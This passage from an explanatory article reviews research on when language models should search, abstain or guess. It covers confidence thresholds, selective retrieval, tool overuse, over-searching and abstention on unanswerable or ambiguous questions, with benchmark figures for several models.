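| Search, find nothing, then abstain | −0.10 |
| Search, find nothing, then guess | −0.70 |

If the model abstains whenever the search fails, searching beats thinking when the chance of finding a good page is above about 31%. For a company's internal records or last week's news, thinking is unlikely to give the model a good reason to be more confident, so the choice is between searching and abstaining. For a well-documented public fact, thinking may be enough.

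The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that gives the wrong answer "1924" nine times out of ten appears 90% confident, so under the rule it would still answer.

Telling models the rule doesn't make them follow it, either. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models that were free to abstain and were told the penalty for a wrong answer. The penalties were 1, 5, 25 and 100 points, equivalent to confidence thresholds of 50%, 83%, 96% and 99%. The models almost never abstained, and their accuracy hardly changed with the penalty. The main results come from school mathematics, where strong models are nearly always right and have little reason to abstain, but the paper reports that penalties also rarely led to reliable abstention on its medical and advanced science questions. It proposes training models with the penalty instead of only stating it.

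*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, gives an idea of how much guessing can lower a model's score. Only three models scored above zero when it came out in November 2025. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting tied for the best accuracy, at 39%, but when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time instead of abstaining. Newer models have appeared since.

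### Searching only when needed

Searching for every question is slow and expensive, and it can replace a right answer with a wrong one. When Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 one retrieved paragraph per question, 17% of its answers went from wrong to right and 10% went from right to wrong. The paragraph contained the correct answer in 88% of the cases that improved and only 14% of those that got worse.

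They therefore had the system search only when the subject of the question had few Wikipedia page views, with a separate cut-off for each kind of question, such as who directed a film or where someone was born. The best version, which had the model write its own background passage for well-known subjects, answered 46.5% of the questions correctly, 5.3 percentage points more than any method that treated all questions alike. Selective search also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by up to half.

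Page views are a crude guide to what a particular model has stored. *When to Retrieve* (2024) points out that the popularity scores came with that one set of questions, so the method doesn't transfer to others. With Llama 2 7B, a small model, the method led to a search on 99.86% of the questions, so it avoided almost no searches.

Later systems decide whether to search based on the question's difficulty or the model's uncertainty. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) describes small classifiers that predict whether a question needs zero, one or several searches, and systems that search when the model produces words with low confidence. It warns that a classifier built around one model may not suit another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Self-RAG, a 2023 method that trains the model to trigger a search when its draft is uncertain and to critique its own text.

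*When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) places the decision whether to search between reasoning steps, so a model can answer one part of a question from memory and look up the next. Its system made 47% fewer searches than one that searches at fixed intervals, and 25% fewer than Search-R1, which learned through rewards when to search. The system was also more accurate than both.

Commercial assistants differ widely in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 real user prompts to four models. A judge model rated how factual the answers were, out of 5.

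| | Prompts searched | Rating with search | Same prompts, search off | Prompts it chose not to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 14% | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 58% | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok-4.3 | 77% | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83% | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

Search made three of the models more factual. Claude, which searched most, became slightly less factual, although its answers were more complete. The ratings are rough, since the judge came within one point of human raters only 67 to 77% of the time.

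The last column is thin evidence for Amani and colleagues' conclusion that models are good at recognising when they don't need to search. The prompts that a model answered from memory may have been easier, and the comparison does not include those prompts with search forced on. Instructions explain part of the difference in how often models search. When the researchers gave the older o4-mini the search instructions of GPT-5.3-chat, it searched on 478 prompts instead of 634, still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat.

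Models often fail to search when they should, and they sometimes call tools that can't help. In the news test by Pathirage and Srijomkwan, Mistral Small searched for only 39 of 191 recent facts, although it answered 38 of those 39 correctly. It abstained on 90 of the other 152, as if it had detected the gap in its knowledge but still did not search. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that leading models called a tool 19.8% of the time when none of the available tools was relevant.

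Even when a model has good reason to search, it can search too many times. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) let o4-mini search up to 19 times per question. Its accuracy stopped improving at around seven searches, while the cost kept rising.

### Questions that no document answers

For some questions the only sound response is to abstain, ask what the user means or point out the mistake in the question. Xie and colleagues tested three kinds, each matched with similar answerable questions:

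- The answer is unknown, as in who won the 2030 World Cup.
- The question assumes something false, as in how many eggs tigers lay.
- The question leaves out something necessary. "What is the capital of Georgia?" could mean the country or the US state.

With search, the average accuracy of nine models on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, they abstained less often, with the average falling from about 54% to 48%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of that fall. Without it, the average falls from 52.7% to 50.2%, so for most of the models search did little harm but didn't help them abstain. The models did worst on the questions with something missing, abstaining on only 22% of them with search.

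In the *Minecraft* test described earlier, a single round of retrieval made models abstain more. The content of the retrieved pages may explain part of the difference. When all the retrieved documents indicated that a question had no answer, the models tested by Xie and colleagues abstained 89 to 99% of the time. When all the documents seemed to support some answer, the models abstained 16 to 20% of the time. But people mostly write about what they know, and only 13 to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer.

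Adding ten artificial documents of that kind for every question raised abstention only from 50.2% to 53.8%, averaged over six models. Putting examples of good abstention in the instructions raised it to 63.4% but lowered accuracy on the answerable questions by 1.8 points. More reasoning did not help o4-mini, which abstained slightly less at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest, while each correct response cost almost three times as much.

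A confidence threshold also works poorly for these questions. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters and found that confidence in an answer helped separate right answers from wrong ones but barely separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones. On real questions from Reddit, some of which rested on a false assumption, confidence scored between 0.49 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Signals in the models' internal activity scored 0.69 to 0.78. Telling a model to check a question's assumptions backfired, because it challenged sound assumptions as well as false ones.

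Wagner therefore uses two thresholds, one for whether the question has an answer and one for whether the model's answer is right. The aim was for the model to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and to give wrong answers to at most half of the answerable ones it got wrong or could get wrong. Within those limits, Llama 3.1 8B could keep 75% of its correct answers with two thresholds and 31% with one.

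How well a model abstains also depends on where the answer is missing from. Şenol and colleagues switched off search and reasoning and found that 14 models abstained on between 28% (GPT-4o mini) and 86% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) of the questions. When a supplied document had the requested value blacked out, the models as a group abstained 96.6% of the time, and they gave the value 99.2% of the time once the researchers restored it. A visible redaction is a much stronger hint than a retrieved page that never mentions the value, which may be why models did so much worse with insufficient passages in other tests.

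Doing well on one kind of question did not mean doing well on the other. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best overall score on invented people and things but came eleventh on the redacted documents, while Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth on invented people and things and first on the redacted documents. The automatic labels in this study also missed some cautious answers, and in a hand-checked sample they put the rate at which models held back about 14 percentage points too low.

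A more capable model is not necessarily better at abstaining. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) reports that models committed to an answer on 0 to 100% of unknowable questions, with no clear relation to their ability. It also cites a separate study of AI agents, in which the best of 17 frontier models scored only 59.5% on matched pairs of tasks. That study concluded that improving task-solving alone will not close the gap. A developer who needs a model to abstain when a search finds nothing therefore has to test for that directly, on the kind of question users ask.
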